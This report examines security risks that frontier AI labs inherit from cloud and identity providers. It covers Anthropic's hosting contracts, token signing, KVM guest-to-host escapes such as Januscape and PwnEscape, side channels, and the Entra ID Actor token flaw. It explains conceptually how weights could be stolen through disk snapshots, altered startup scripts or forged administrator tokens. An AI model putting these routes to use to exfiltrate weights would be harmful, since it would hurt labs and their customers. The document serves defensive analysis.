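# Security risks that AI labs inherit from their cloud and identity providers

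## What an AI lab rents and what risk comes with it

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Most of them do a large part of their computing on machines that another company owns, houses or manages, and their employees may log in through a service run by yet another company. The most valuable things to steal from those machines are a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab. The machines also hold training data, customers' prompts and staff credentials.

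A lab can lose its model weights without making a mistake, because an attacker may find a flaw in a cloud provider's software, steal one of the provider's secret keys or bribe one of its technicians. In this report, inherited risk means the risk of compromise through a provider's systems or staff that exists even if the customer's own code and configuration have no flaw. A lab's inherited risk depends in part on how much it rents and from how many companies.

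### Who hosts whom

Anthropic is the best documented case, because it is preparing to sell shares to the public and US law requires it to describe its large contracts and risks to investors. It submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it twice in early November. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that cloud providers own the data centres and the GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation) that run Anthropic's models. Sean (2026) lists the minimum payments in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*: $121.3 billion to Google up to July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon up to April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft up to June 2033. Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, so it cannot easily leave a provider if it finds that provider's security inadequate.

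SpaceX is the fourth large host. Anthropic agreed between May and October 2026 to pay up to $120.5 billion through 2029 to use SpaceX's GPUs, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). These contracts are easier to end than the other hosts'. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes two agreements, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, that either side can end on 90 days' notice.

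All four hosts compete with Anthropic, their tenant. SpaceX owns the rival lab SpaceXAI, and Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own computing needs first or "gain insight" into its business, as Forlini reports. What a host can learn in the ordinary course of hosting is a commercial concern, but it is also a security concern because an intruder inside the host could learn at least as much.

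Specialised hosts are harder to count. Kahn names Nscale and Lambda. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found an $11.6 billion commitment to Akamai, a company best known for delivering web content, that appears only in Akamai's filings. A tie to CoreWeave, another specialist in renting out GPUs, appeared only in CoreWeave's press releases and an investor presentation. An outsider therefore could not compile a full list of the companies holding Anthropic's assets from its prospectus. Some of these hosts are also growing very fast. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that Anthropic's yearly commitment to Nscale is about 23 times Nscale's revenue. A company of that size has to build its security staff at the same pace as its data centres, though the ratio is not definite evidence about Nscale's security.

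Under a newer programme, Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips and places them in dedicated facilities that others operate on its behalf, according to the prospectus as quoted in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Forlini, who quotes the prospectus less closely, describes the programme as in essence the company setting up its own data centres, which overstates Anthropic's ownership. One of the operators is Fluidstack, and the first site began running in 2026. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

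Anthropic rents data centres from different kinds of companies. Theseus Infrastructure, a venture of Macquarie Asset Management's funds and the Singaporean investor GIC, will develop and operate sites solely for Anthropic (Dina, *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, 2026). TeraWulf is leasing it a campus in Kentucky for 20 years at $19 billion, with the first phase due in the second half of 2027 (ServerNews, *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data*, 2026, Russian trade press). Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations totalled $900.9 billion in the amendment of 10 November, most of it for computing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

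OpenAI also rents computing from several providers. In October 2025 it committed to buying another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and in November 2025 it announced a seven-year, $38 billion agreement with Amazon Web Services. It had signed large contracts with Oracle and CoreWeave earlier that year. These amounts have probably changed since.

Google DeepMind is at the other end of the range, because its parent designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and runs its own cloud, which also hosts Anthropic. SpaceXAI's parent also owns GPUs. Meta builds its own data centres but also rents, and in September 2025 it signed a contract with CoreWeave worth up to $14.2 billion. Dina reports that Meta has moved $279 billion of data-centre leases off its balance sheet and that Google guarantees $44 billion of rent on buildings it will never own.

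### A training run and a query

Suppose an engineer at an AI lab wants to start a training run on rented machines. She first logs in through an identity provider, a service that checks who a user is and confirms it to other systems. Okta and Microsoft sell widely used ones. The service checks her password and a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key, and then issues a token, a short piece of text that contains her name, the issuer, the system she may use and when the token expires.

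The lab's other systems never see an engineer's password, only the token that the identity provider issues after checking her identity. Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. One kind, the session token, keeps her logged in so that she doesn't have to repeat the check at every click. The identity provider handles the lab's credentials and its list of users, but no model weights pass through it. It still poses a risk to the weights, because anyone who can log in as the right engineer can fetch them from wherever they are stored.

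A digital signature prevents the engineer from forging a token in her director's name. The issuer holds two mathematically linked numbers, a signing key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. One formula produces the signature from the token's text and the signing key. A second formula uses the public key to check the signature against the text. If even one letter of the text changes, the check fails. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the signing key from the public key. With the public key, a receiving system can check a token in a fraction of a second without contacting the issuer.

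A valid signature shows that someone with the signing key signed the token, but not who. A thief with a copy of the key can therefore write a token for any user the key covers, and every system that relies only on the signature will accept it.

The engineer uses her genuine token to ask the cloud provider for two thousand machines. Her request goes to the control plane, the provider's management systems, which create machines, attach disks, grant permissions and store customers' settings. Software there checks the token, looks up what her account may do and picks the servers. The provider writes and runs all of this software. The lab's whole configuration passes through it, including which disks exist, who may open them and which networks connect them. The encryption keys for the stored data often pass through it too, if the lab lets the provider's key service keep them.

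A hypervisor, also run by the provider, starts one or more virtual machines on each chosen server, which are computers made by software. Programs inside a virtual machine use a processor, memory and a disk as they would on a real machine, but the hypervisor gives them only a share of the physical hardware and blocks access to the rest. Two tenants, meaning separate customers of the same cloud, can therefore share a server without being able to read each other's memory. For large training jobs, some providers rent out the bare machine without a hypervisor, but they still control the management chip, which can restart the server or reinstall its software. In both cases, the training data and the weights normally sit unencrypted in the server's memory while the job runs. If there is a hypervisor, it can ordinarily read the memory assigned to its virtual machines.

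The bottom layer is the building, with its power supply, cabling and repair staff. The cloud provider or a landlord such as TeraWulf may run it. Parts often fail during a training run on thousands of processors, so technicians who don't work for the lab routinely handle machines with the lab's data on them. Because of these failures, the training program also saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the weights so far, every few hours or less. By the end of the run, the host's storage may hold dozens of copies of the model from different points in training.

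A customer's program sends a prompt along with an access key, which, like a bearer token, works for anyone who presents it. Encryption protects the prompt as it crosses the internet, but a server in the data centre decrypts it because a model ordinarily cannot work on encrypted text. The prompt, the answer and the model's weights are then all in the memory of a rented machine. If the customer buys access to the model through a cloud provider's own service, such as Amazon Bedrock, the provider also checks the customer's identity and handles the prompt before it reaches the model.

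Anthropic spreads this work across hosts. Forlini describes the company's "proprietary orchestration layer", software that assigns jobs to four families of chips at several cloud providers, which lowers costs and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier. But spreading the work also makes the model's weights harder to protect. A model can run only where its weights are, so every additional host that serves it holds another copy, and stealing any one copy is enough to obtain the model.

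### A test for inherited risk

A lab inherited the risk behind a compromise if the compromise would have been possible even with perfect code and settings on the lab's side. Some thefts from rented machines don't meet this test because they depend on flaws in the lab's own code or settings.

An intruder who copied the signing key of a lab's identity provider could forge a token in a senior engineer's name and download a checkpoint. Intruders took the first two steps in 2023, when they used a key stolen from Microsoft to forge tokens and get into other people's email. The lab's software would be working correctly when it accepted the forged token, because the signature would be valid. The lab inherits this risk from its provider, since even perfect settings at the lab would not prevent the download if the engineer had good reason to have access to the checkpoint.

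Suppose an employee makes a storage bucket, a folder in the provider's storage service, readable by anyone on the internet, and a stranger finds the checkpoint there. This risk is the lab's own because correct settings would have kept the stranger out, even though the provider supplies the machines and storage software and its menus may have made the mistake easy. Providers' contracts generally assign this risk to the customer too.

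A password left unchanged after a breach is harder to classify, because the risk may be inherited or the lab's own depending on whether the lab knew of the theft when the password was used. In one example, intruders copy a provider's records on 20 February, including a password that the lab's automated systems use. The provider tells the lab on 1 March, but the lab does nothing, and the intruders log in on 20 April. A perfect lab would have replaced the password in March, so the April login counts as the lab's own risk. If the intruders had used the password on 25 February, before anyone had warned the lab, the risk would have been inherited. The longer a provider takes to notice a breach or report it, the longer the lab's risk remains inherited.

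"Perfect" must therefore mean free of error given what the lab could know at the time and what the provider offered. The choice of provider can't count as a setting, because with hindsight a lab could have avoided almost any of these losses by choosing another one, and almost no risk would then be inherited. The test identifies where a risk comes from but doesn't measure its size. A lab can reduce the damage from a forged token, for instance by letting fewer accounts reach the weights, even if it can't prevent the forgery.

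### Why better auditing does not remove it

Anthropic and Google DeepMind could both lose model weights through the same flaw in the hypervisor of Google's cloud. For Anthropic, a tenant, the risk is inherited, while for Google DeepMind the flaw is in its own company's code. Google's engineers can read the faulty code, replace it and monitor the servers it runs on. A tenant may be unable to do some or all of these things, and even good AI tools for auditing code make up for very little of that.

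A lab can run an auditing tool only on software it has a copy of, and only some of the provider's code is public. Many clouds build their hypervisors on KVM, a part of Linux that anyone may inspect, and Amazon has published a small hypervisor called Firecracker. Control planes and commercial identity services are mostly closed. Good tools can find flaws in a compiled program without its source code, but the lab doesn't have the compiled programs for these closed services either. It can only send requests to a web address, and contracts generally forbid customers from attacking the shared systems behind that address to look for weaknesses.

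If the lab's tools find a vulnerability in KVM, the lab can report it, and the maintainers can publish a patch within days. But only the cloud provider can install the patch on the server that holds the lab's weights. Until it does, the lab remains exposed, and attackers can use the published patch to locate the vulnerability.

A lab also depends on its provider to detect breaches that leave the code unchanged. Even perfect code doesn't help when an intruder copies a signing key, a technician steals a disk, or an administrator takes a bribe. Someone has to watch the running system to notice, and the people who can do that work for the provider. The lab sees records of activity in its own account, which the provider's systems write. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which code and settings it is running, narrows this gap for some machines.

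For a lab that rents virtual machines from a large cloud, the usual position is roughly this:

| Layer | Can the lab read the code? | Who can install a repair? | What can the lab observe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and hardware | Rarely; most of the built-in software is closed | The owner or operator | Little; guards, cameras and repair records belong to the operator |
| Hypervisor | Sometimes, where the provider builds on public code | The provider | Little from inside a virtual machine, unless the hardware offers attestation |
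| Control plane | No | The provider | Activity in its own account |
| Identity provider | No | The provider | Logins by its own users |

Other rental arrangements change these limits. In a building reserved for Anthropic, with chips leased directly, the company could run its own hypervisor and management software, which would let it inspect and fix both. It is unclear from the published accounts of Anthropic Direct whether the company does this. Even then, Fluidstack or another operator would run the site, its staff could physically reach the machines, and the chipmakers would still supply the chips' firmware.

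## The hypervisor and the isolation of customers from one another

A lab that rents a virtual machine usually doesn't know who else is renting one on the same server. It could be a small business, a student or an attacker who signed up with a stolen payment card. The hypervisor has to keep that attacker's programs away from the lab's memory. In a guest-to-host escape, code inside a virtual machine (the guest) reaches the memory of the physical machine it runs on (the host) or takes control of that machine. From there, an attacker can usually reach the other guests too.

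### How a hypervisor confines a guest

A guest's operating system numbers its memory from zero, as it would on a physical computer. These numbers don't match positions in the server's memory chips, so the processor translates them using the nested page table, which the hypervisor prepares. The table maps memory in pages, which are blocks of usually 4 kilobytes. One entry might link the guest's page 5 to the host's page 81,204. If a guest tries to use a page with no entry, the processor pauses the guest and hands control to the hypervisor, which adds an entry or blocks the access. A guest can't read its neighbour's memory because no entry in the guest's table points to it.

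An attacker who makes the processor use a forged table can point its entries at any page of the server's memory. Reading those pages exposes other customers' passwords, prompts or model weights. Writing to them is worse, because they include the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. The attacker can change the kernel to take over the server and every guest on it.

A guest also needs a disk and a network card, which programs on the host emulate. QEMU is the best known of these programs, and Amazon's Firecracker emulates far fewer devices. Such a program has to process whatever the guest sends, so a bug in it may let the guest run code inside the program. VENOM, the subject of DigitalOcean's *Update on CVE-2015-3456, aka the VENOM Security Vulnerability* (2015), was a bug in QEMU's emulated floppy-disk controller. An attacker who exploits such a bug gets only the program's permissions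 on the server. Careful providers limit these permissions, so the attacker needs a second bug to get further.

On many clouds, the host's kernel includes KVM, the part of Linux that manages the nested page tables, and it also forwards the guests' network packets. A bug in any kernel code that guests can reach may give an attacker control of the whole machine.

Providers rewrite the emulated devices more than KVM. Wilhelm (2021), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, thought it safe to assume that the big clouds don't run an unmodified QEMU, but thought they were unlikely to have changed KVM's smaller code base heavily. One bug in KVM can therefore work against many providers. *An EPYC escape* (2021) describes such a bug, which Wilhelm found in KVM's code for AMD processors. Wilhelm believed it was the first public account of a KVM escape that didn't rely on a program such as QEMU.

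### The forged page table on DigitalOcean

Oren Yomtov of the security firm Terra Security found another bug in KVM's AMD code in 2026. The researchers read about 127 GB of the host server's memory from inside their own virtual machine at the cloud provider DigitalOcean, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026). On a shared server, that memory can include other customers' virtual machines.

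The bug concerns nested virtualisation, which lets a guest run guests of its own. For each virtual processor, KVM keeps a pointer, a stored address that the processor uses to find the current page table. While an inner guest runs, the pointer leads to the inner guest's table. When the inner guest stops, KVM has to point it back to the outer guest's table. KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312*, drawing on Terra's analysis, explains that one kind of reset skipped that step. The outer guest then resumed with a pointer to a page that the kernel had freed for other uses. Once the kernel had reused the page, the outer guest could control what the processor read there, including entries for memory that the hypervisor had never assigned to that guest.

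The researchers first recovered the text that identifies the host kernel's version, which showed that they had left their own guest's memory. They mapped DigitalOcean's memory read-only and tested writing on their own AMD server, which had no other customers. There the guest changed 32 bytes of the host kernel's memory, and the researchers confirmed the change using a module inside that kernel. They didn't take over a DigitalOcean server, and they had good reason not to experiment on a kernel that other customers depended on, but the same forged table allows both reading and writing.

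An attack requires an AMD processor, nested virtualisation switched on at the host, and control of a guest. Anyone who pays for a virtual machine at a public cloud has full control of a guest. The requirement for nested virtualisation rules out more targets, because many providers that Terra surveyed had not enabled it on AMD, although the Linux kernel's record of the bug, as quoted by KBY Technologies, gives "on" as the default. An attacker normally can't choose the server, so one who wanted a particular lab's data would have to rent many guests and hope that one landed on the same server as the lab's.

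The bug came from a 2022 security fix for a different bug in nested virtualisation. The fix changed how KVM returned to the outer guest after a reset but missed the page-table pointer. The mistake stayed in the public code for almost four years.

The severity ratings differ. The Linux kernel's team scored the bug 8.8 out of 10. The Hacker News reports that Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, gave it a preliminary 5.6 and counted only the danger of a crash. KBY Technologies, writing a day later, reports that Red Hat's assessment was similar to the kernel team's except that it judged the attack harder to carry out. That difference alone wouldn't lower the score so far, so Red Hat may have revised its assessment in between. A crash-only rating seems inconsistent with the 127 GB read from a working cloud. KBY Technologies attributes the low scores to the small number of exposed machines,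 which makes more sense but doesn't reduce the risk to a customer on one of them. DigitalOcean treated the bug as critical.

Terra reported the bug through DigitalOcean's bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security problems. KVM's maintainers learned of it on 21 October and merged a fix on 2 November. Fixed kernels came out on 17 November, and Terra published its analysis the next day. DigitalOcean repaired its servers with a live patch, which changes a kernel while it is running, and told customers they didn't need to do anything. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, still listed its stable releases as vulnerable on 21 November.

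Linux development is public, so a skilled reader could have noticed the fix on 2 November and worked out the bug from it, about two weeks before the fixed kernels were available. The Hacker News, citing the virtualisation software maker VirtFusion, says there are no reports of the bug being used outside research. This is weak evidence that no attacks have happened, because no guidance exists for detecting a past attempt.

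### PwnEscape and the network code

A flawless KVM would not have prevented PwnEscape, an escape that researchers at the security company pwn.ai found in August 2026, because the weakness was in Linux's networking code. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, had offered rewards from a $1 million pool to anyone who could break the isolation of Sandbox, its service for running customers' code. Yibelo's *PwnEscape* recounts that the team found the weakness within three days.

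Network packets carry a checksum, a number calculated from their contents that lets the receiver detect damage. To save work, Linux accepts packets from a guest with the checksum unfinished and a note of where to write it. The host checked the packet's header, then later wrote the checksum at the noted position without making sure that the position lay after the header. A guest could therefore alter a header the host had already approved. The flaw at first seemed to reveal only 32 bytes of host memory, but the team developed it into a full takeover of the host.

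The researchers read host memory from Vercel's live sandboxes but ran code on a host only in lab tests, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). Yibelo describes the sandbox as hardened beyond normal industry standards and says the team found no misconfiguration. Vercel's customers therefore inherited a risk that Vercel had itself inherited from Linux. The kernel's developers had released a patch by 19 October, when Cimpanu (2026) summarised the bug in *PwnEscape vulnerability lets you escape KVM*.

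### Januscape and the time it takes to patch a fleet

Januscape affected more servers than Terra's bug because it worked on both Intel and AMD processors. Kim disclosed it on 6 July in *Januscape* (2026) and warned that it threatened large public clouds that offer nested virtualisation. KVM keeps copies of page tables for inner guests, and before reusing a copy it checked that the page number matched but not that the copy served the same purpose. The fix added one line, according to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that the bug had been in Linux for 16 years and that Google paid $250,000 for it. University of Wisconsin–Madison staff knew of no attacks that used the bug when the university published its *Cybersecurity Announcement*, but demonstration code was already public.

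Two providers have described how they repaired their servers, which shows how long a customer can remain exposed to a known bug. DigitalOcean had a working live patch about 75 minutes after the first alert and protected thousands of servers within roughly two days. The longest waits were on a few hundred servers in its "dedicated" fleet, which DigitalOcean says customers choose for isolation and availability. These servers ran an older kernel that the official fix didn't cover. Rather than rush an unproven patch onto them, the company began moving customers' machines to rebuilt servers while engineers tested the patch. It finished the work on 14 July, eight days after disclosure.

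OVHcloud, a French provider, had to protect about a million virtual machines on tens of thousands of servers from the Januscape bug. In OVHcloud's own test, the bug crashed an unpatched server in about two minutes. *CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) patching campaign* explains why the company rejected quicker remedies. Live patching would have required it to loosen protections in its kernels. It could have switched off nested virtualisation, but it didn't know which customers relied on the feature, and it used the feature to move running virtual machines between servers.

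OVHcloud therefore rebooted its servers without waiting for customers' consent, and finished on the eleventh day. The forced reboots corrupted data on several virtual machines. OVHcloud at first published no status page, to avoid revealing the order in which it was patching, and some customers found out only when their machines went down.

A customer could do little during those days except shut its machines down or move them. Moving takes time, and another provider may be no further along with its own repairs. Rebooting also disrupts a lab's training run, because restarting one server can halt a job on thousands of processors and lose all its work since the last checkpoint. The lab and its host may therefore both be tempted to postpone the reboot.

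### Side channels between virtual machines

Side-channel attacks work even if the page tables are correct. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the abandoned work still changes which data is in the cache, a small and fast memory inside the processor. An attacker's program can detect these changes by timing its own memory reads and infer some of the data the processor was handling.

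Researchers keep finding such leaks across the boundary between guest and host. VMScape, from 2025, lets a guest leak data from a host program such as QEMU by influencing the processor's guesses while that program runs, according to 4n6 Beat's *Ubuntu’s USN‑7860‑5 patches VMSCAPE (CVE‑2025‑40300) in HWE kernels*. In August 2026 researchers showed that a precisely timed interruption could weaken Safe RET, Linux's standard defence against an earlier attack on AMD processors. They also described similar timing attacks on Intel processors.

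DigitalOcean learned of the Safe RET problem in late July and classed it as a possible leak from host to guest on shared servers. The affected code was spread through the kernel, with no single function to replace, so DigitalOcean couldn't use a live patch this time and had to reboot all of its roughly 1,600 AMD servers. It finished on 5 August, one day before AMD published the details. Unlike with Januscape, customers were never exposed to a publicly known bug, but that depended on DigitalOcean being among the companies AMD warned in advance.

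Three flaws in AMD's Turin processors, which Google Cloud warned about in November 2026, can instead leak data between programs inside the same virtual machine (The Hacker News, *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data*, 2026). Customers had to update their own operating systems and then stop and restart the machines. A lab inherits this risk until it receives the warning and the patch, after which it is responsible for any machines it leaves unpatched.

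Side channels are a poor way to steal a large model, because they usually leak data slowly. At an assumed rate of 1,000 bytes a second, copying a one-terabyte checkpoint would take about 32 years. A 32-byte encryption key would leak in a fraction of a second at that rate once a thief had found it, and the right key may be enough to get the checkpoint from storage.

### Whole machines and shared machines

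Hostile neighbours matter less on the servers that train frontier models. A large training job normally uses every GPU in each server it runs on, which leaves no useful room for another customer. Theseus Infrastructure is also due to operate whole sites for Anthropic alone. On a single-tenant server, an attacker has to get into one of the tenant's own virtual machines before they can make use of an escape, as KBY Technologies points out about Terra's bug. But labs publish little about which of their jobs run on reserved machines, so outsiders have to infer most of this from the size of the jobs and the contracts.

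A customer that rents a whole machine may also be getting one that had a previous tenant. The provider has to clear the disks and check the firmware before handing the machine over, and the new tenant can't easily confirm that it did. A better hypervisor wouldn't remove this risk, because it comes from the provider's procedures.

Labs also need many smaller machines, for example to compile code, run tests, serve websites or run models that fit on a single GPU. These jobs don't fill a server, so a lab that rents ordinary virtual machines for them will often share the hardware with other customers. A build machine may hold no weights, but its memory can contain source code and access keys. If one of those keys opens the storage where the lab keeps its checkpoints, an escape on a shared server can do the lab as much harm as one on a training server. The lab can limit the damage by giving such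 machines keys that open very little and expire quickly, or by renting whole machines for sensitive small jobs.

Renting whole machines doesn't keep a lab off shared hardware if the company renting them divides them among its own customers. Vercel Sandbox runs on entire Amazon servers, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026). Vercel is Amazon's only tenant on those servers, but it runs its own customers' code there in separate Firecracker virtual machines. A lab that uses a service like this shares servers with the service's other customers, and its contract with the service may not mention the underlying cloud provider.

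It is similarly hard to tell where a reseller's models run. DigitalOcean's *Recent Release Notes* (2026) list OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 among the models available through its service, but don't state where the weights are. They describe one feature as covering "DigitalOcean-hosted models", which suggests that other models run elsewhere and that DigitalOcean only forwards the prompts. If so, an escape on its servers could expose prompts and access keys but not those labs' weights.

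### What AI-assisted bug finding changes

Researchers disclosed at least six guest-to-host escapes from Linux hosts between June and November 2026. They include Januscape, PwnEscape and Terra's bug, as well as ITScape in June (VPNCentral, *PoC Released for ITScape Linux Kernel KVM Escape Vulnerability*), Zapscape in August (VirtFusion, *Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561)*, 2026) and a September bug (The Hacker News, *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access*, 2026). ITScape and the September bug affect servers with ARM processors, so the problem isn't limited to Intel and AMD.

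AI contributed to at least one of these discoveries. Yibelo explains that in the PwnEscape project, people chose the questions and directed the work, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the source code analysis and explored possible attacks. The public accounts of the other five discoveries don't establish how much AI helped, so the number of escapes alone can't show that AI caused the increase.

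There is a good case that this work makes tenants safer. A lab with strong models can search KVM's public code, and each bug it reports is one fewer for criminals or spies to use. Human reviewers missed Januscape for 16 years, so old bugs evidently remained. Because providers leave KVM mostly unmodified, one fix can help the customers of many clouds. AI may also catch faulty fixes like the 2022 patch before they reach a provider's servers.

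But attackers can run the same tools on the same code, and they need to find only one bug that the defenders missed. DigitalOcean expects less warning next time, because AI is shortening the time between a bug's announcement and the first working attack. DigitalOcean's eight days and OVHcloud's eleven were fast for the industry, but an attacker who can turn a published fix into an attack within hours would have had most of that time to use it. Only the provider can shorten this period, and its contractual duties to patch are often vague. In the meantime, encrypting guest memory could make a stolen copy of a server's memory much less useful.

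Unless providers patch faster, more frequent discoveries could therefore make tenants less safe for a while, even as KVM improves. The net effect depends on how many serious bugs remain in KVM and the code around it, which nobody knows.

A lab can also ask its provider to switch off features it doesn't need. Switching off nested virtualisation would have blocked Januscape and Terra's bug, but not PwnEscape's networking bug. On a shared server, the provider would have to switch it off for every guest, because the attack would come from another customer's virtual machine. OVHcloud was unwilling to do that even in an emergency.

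## The provider's control plane

An attacker who controls a provider's management systems can copy a customer's disks, change who may open them and replace the software on the customer's machines, all without escaping from a virtual machine. The control plane already has commands for doing this because customers use them every day, and the provider's servers carry out any command the control plane approves.

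### How an intruder could use it to steal weights

Suppose a lab keeps a checkpoint on a disk attached to one of its training machines. An intruder with control-plane access orders a snapshot, a copy of the disk at one moment, which customers normally use for backups. The intruder then makes a new disk from the snapshot, attaches it to another machine and reads the files there. The training machine keeps running and nobody logs in to it, so its passwords, its user permissions and even a flawless operating system would not prevent the theft.

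Encrypting the disk often doesn't prevent this. Large clouds encrypt disks by default, but their key service usually holds the keys and unlocks a disk for any request with the right permission. The control plane also grants permissions, so the intruder can use it to give an account that permission. A hardware security module (HSM), a device that uses a secret key without releasing it, stops the intruder from copying the key but not from using it, because the device serves any request with valid authorisation. Some clouds let a customer keep the key on a device outside the cloud. The intruder then has to get a request past that device too, but a request sent through the provider's systems may look the same as those the lab routinely approves.

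The intruder could also change what the lab's machines run. When a cloud machine starts, it loads a disk image and usually a startup script, both supplied by the control plane. One extra line in the script could make the next machine that joins the training job upload the checkpoint to an outside address. Many providers also install a small program inside customers' machines that takes commands from the control plane, for example to reset a lost administrator password. An intruder can use this program to run others on a machine that is already on.

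An attacker can get these powers either by breaking into the provider's management software, which may open every customer's account, or by getting that software to accept them as one customer's administrator. If they pose as the administrator using a password that the lab's administrator typed into a fake login page, the risk was the lab's own, but if the provider's software wrongly accepts a stranger as the administrator, the lab inherited the risk.

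A lab that watches its logs closely might notice a theft like this in time. A snapshot ordered through the lab's own account normally appears in that account's activity log, and copying one terabyte out of the data centre at a gigabit per second takes more than two hours. But the provider's systems write those logs, and in 2025 a researcher found a way into Microsoft's control plane that the logs mostly didn't record.

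### The missing tenant check in Entra ID

Entra ID is the Microsoft service that stores an organisation's users and their permissions and issues their login tokens. It is an identity provider, and for Azure customers it is also part of the control plane, because Azure relies on it to decide who may create, copy or delete machines. Each organisation has its own tenant in Entra ID, run by administrators called Global Admins. In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema discovered that he could act as a Global Admin in almost any tenant. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) explains how this was possible.

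The flaw involved Actor tokens, which Microsoft's own services used to act for a user. For example, Exchange, the email service, might open a file in SharePoint, the document service, for a logged-in employee. To do this, Exchange obtained an Actor token from an old internal service and wrapped it in a second token that named the employee. Entra ID signed the Actor token, but the outer token was unsigned, so anyone with a single Actor token could write any name on the outer one and act as that person for the next 24 hours.

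Mollema got an Actor token by adding a login credential to the account that represents Exchange in his own test tenant. He then sent it to Azure AD Graph, an older interface through which programs read and change data in Entra ID. Both the inner and the outer token contain a tenant number. Azure AD Graph checked the signature on the inner token but not whether the two numbers matched. When Mollema put another tenant's number on the outer token, he got an error that the user didn't exist, which meant the interface had accepted the token and looked for the user in the other tenant. He then used the number of a real user there, and Azure AD Graph returned the data he asked for.

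To attack another organisation's tenant, an attacker would have needed the tenant ID, which anyone can look up from the organisation's web domain, and the internal ID of one user. Microsoft had assigned user IDs in sequence, so an attacker could guess a valid one within minutes or hours.

An attacker could also work faster by using guest accounts. When an organisation invites an outsider as a guest, its tenant stores the guest's user number from their home tenant. An attacker could read the guest list in one tenant, use those numbers to enter the guests' home tenants, and repeat the process there, with two requests per tenant. Mollema estimated that within minutes an attacker could have collected enough information to compromise most of the world's tenants. Microsoft's own tenant would have been among the first, because customers often invite its consultants as guests. He tested each step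 only in his own tenants.

Acting as an ordinary user, the attacker could then list the tenant's Global Admins and create a token impersonating one of them. That token worked only on Azure AD Graph, so it couldn't be used to start or copy a virtual machine. But a Global Admin can use Azure AD Graph to create a new administrator account, then log in to that account normally and give it rights over everything the organisation has in Azure. If a lab kept checkpoints in Azure, the attacker could then have run every command needed for the snapshot theft. They wouldn't have needed any secret from Microsoft or the lab, unlike the intruders who forged tokens with a stolen Microsoft signing key in 2023.

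Microsoft's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), the official record of CVE-2025-55241, rates the flaw's severity 10 out of 10. Mollema thought the separate clouds Microsoft runs for some governments were probably safe from an attack launched in the public cloud, because they have their own signing keys.

### What the logs could have shown

Organisations can set access policies in Entra ID, such as requiring administrators to use a hardware key or a company laptop. The Actor token flaw is an unusually clear case of inherited risk because the tokens bypassed these policies completely, so no tenant setting would have helped.

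An attacker could have read a tenant's users, roles, security policies and the recovery keys for its encrypted laptops without leaving a trace the customer could see. Entra ID didn't log when it issued an Actor token, and if it had, the entry would have been in the attacker's tenant. The attacker wrote the outer token without contacting Microsoft, and Azure AD Graph didn't give customers a log of individual requests.

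Changes to a tenant usually left a log entry under the name of a real Global Admin, but the entry unusually paired that name with the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange. Mollema and two other researchers wrote a search for this combination that organisations could run on their old logs. The search excludes changes to groups because Exchange legitimately uses Actor tokens for some of them.

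Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and by 17 July Microsoft had installed a fix worldwide that required nothing from customers. DigitalOcean and OVHcloud took eight and eleven days to protect their servers from Januscape, so a centrally run service has an advantage in speed. In August Microsoft also blocked the use of customers' credentials to obtain Actor tokens for Azure AD Graph. It didn't publish the official record until 4 September, more than seven weeks after the report, and until then customers had no reason to search their logs for an intruder.

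Mollema reports that Microsoft found no abuse of the flaw in its internal records. By late September, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed only a proof of concept in the official record, meaning that the flaw had been demonstrated but no attack was known. How reassuring Microsoft's finding is depends on how likely its records were to show an attack. Suppose an analyst initially sees a 5% chance that someone used the flaw. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 0.5% if the records would have revealed 90% of attacks, but only to about 4% if they would have revealed 20%.

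Mollema doesn't say which records Microsoft searched or how far back they went, and neither he nor Microsoft's record gives the date the flaw first appeared. Microsoft could probably see more than its customers could. An attacker who created administrator accounts or took files would have left log entries, so "no evidence" is a fairly good reason to think that kind of attack didn't happen. It is a much weaker reason to rule out a spy who only read the list of a lab's employees and their permissions, perhaps to pick targets for later.

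### The breaches of October 2026

Attackers got into the control planes of several smaller companies in the autumn of 2026. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) list nine companies that disclosed incidents in October, and they added three more by 3 November. All twelve run software or AI models for other companies or sell tools to developers. Read and McCarthy work for Wiz, which sells cloud security and so benefits from alarm about it, but the companies disclosed the incidents themselves.

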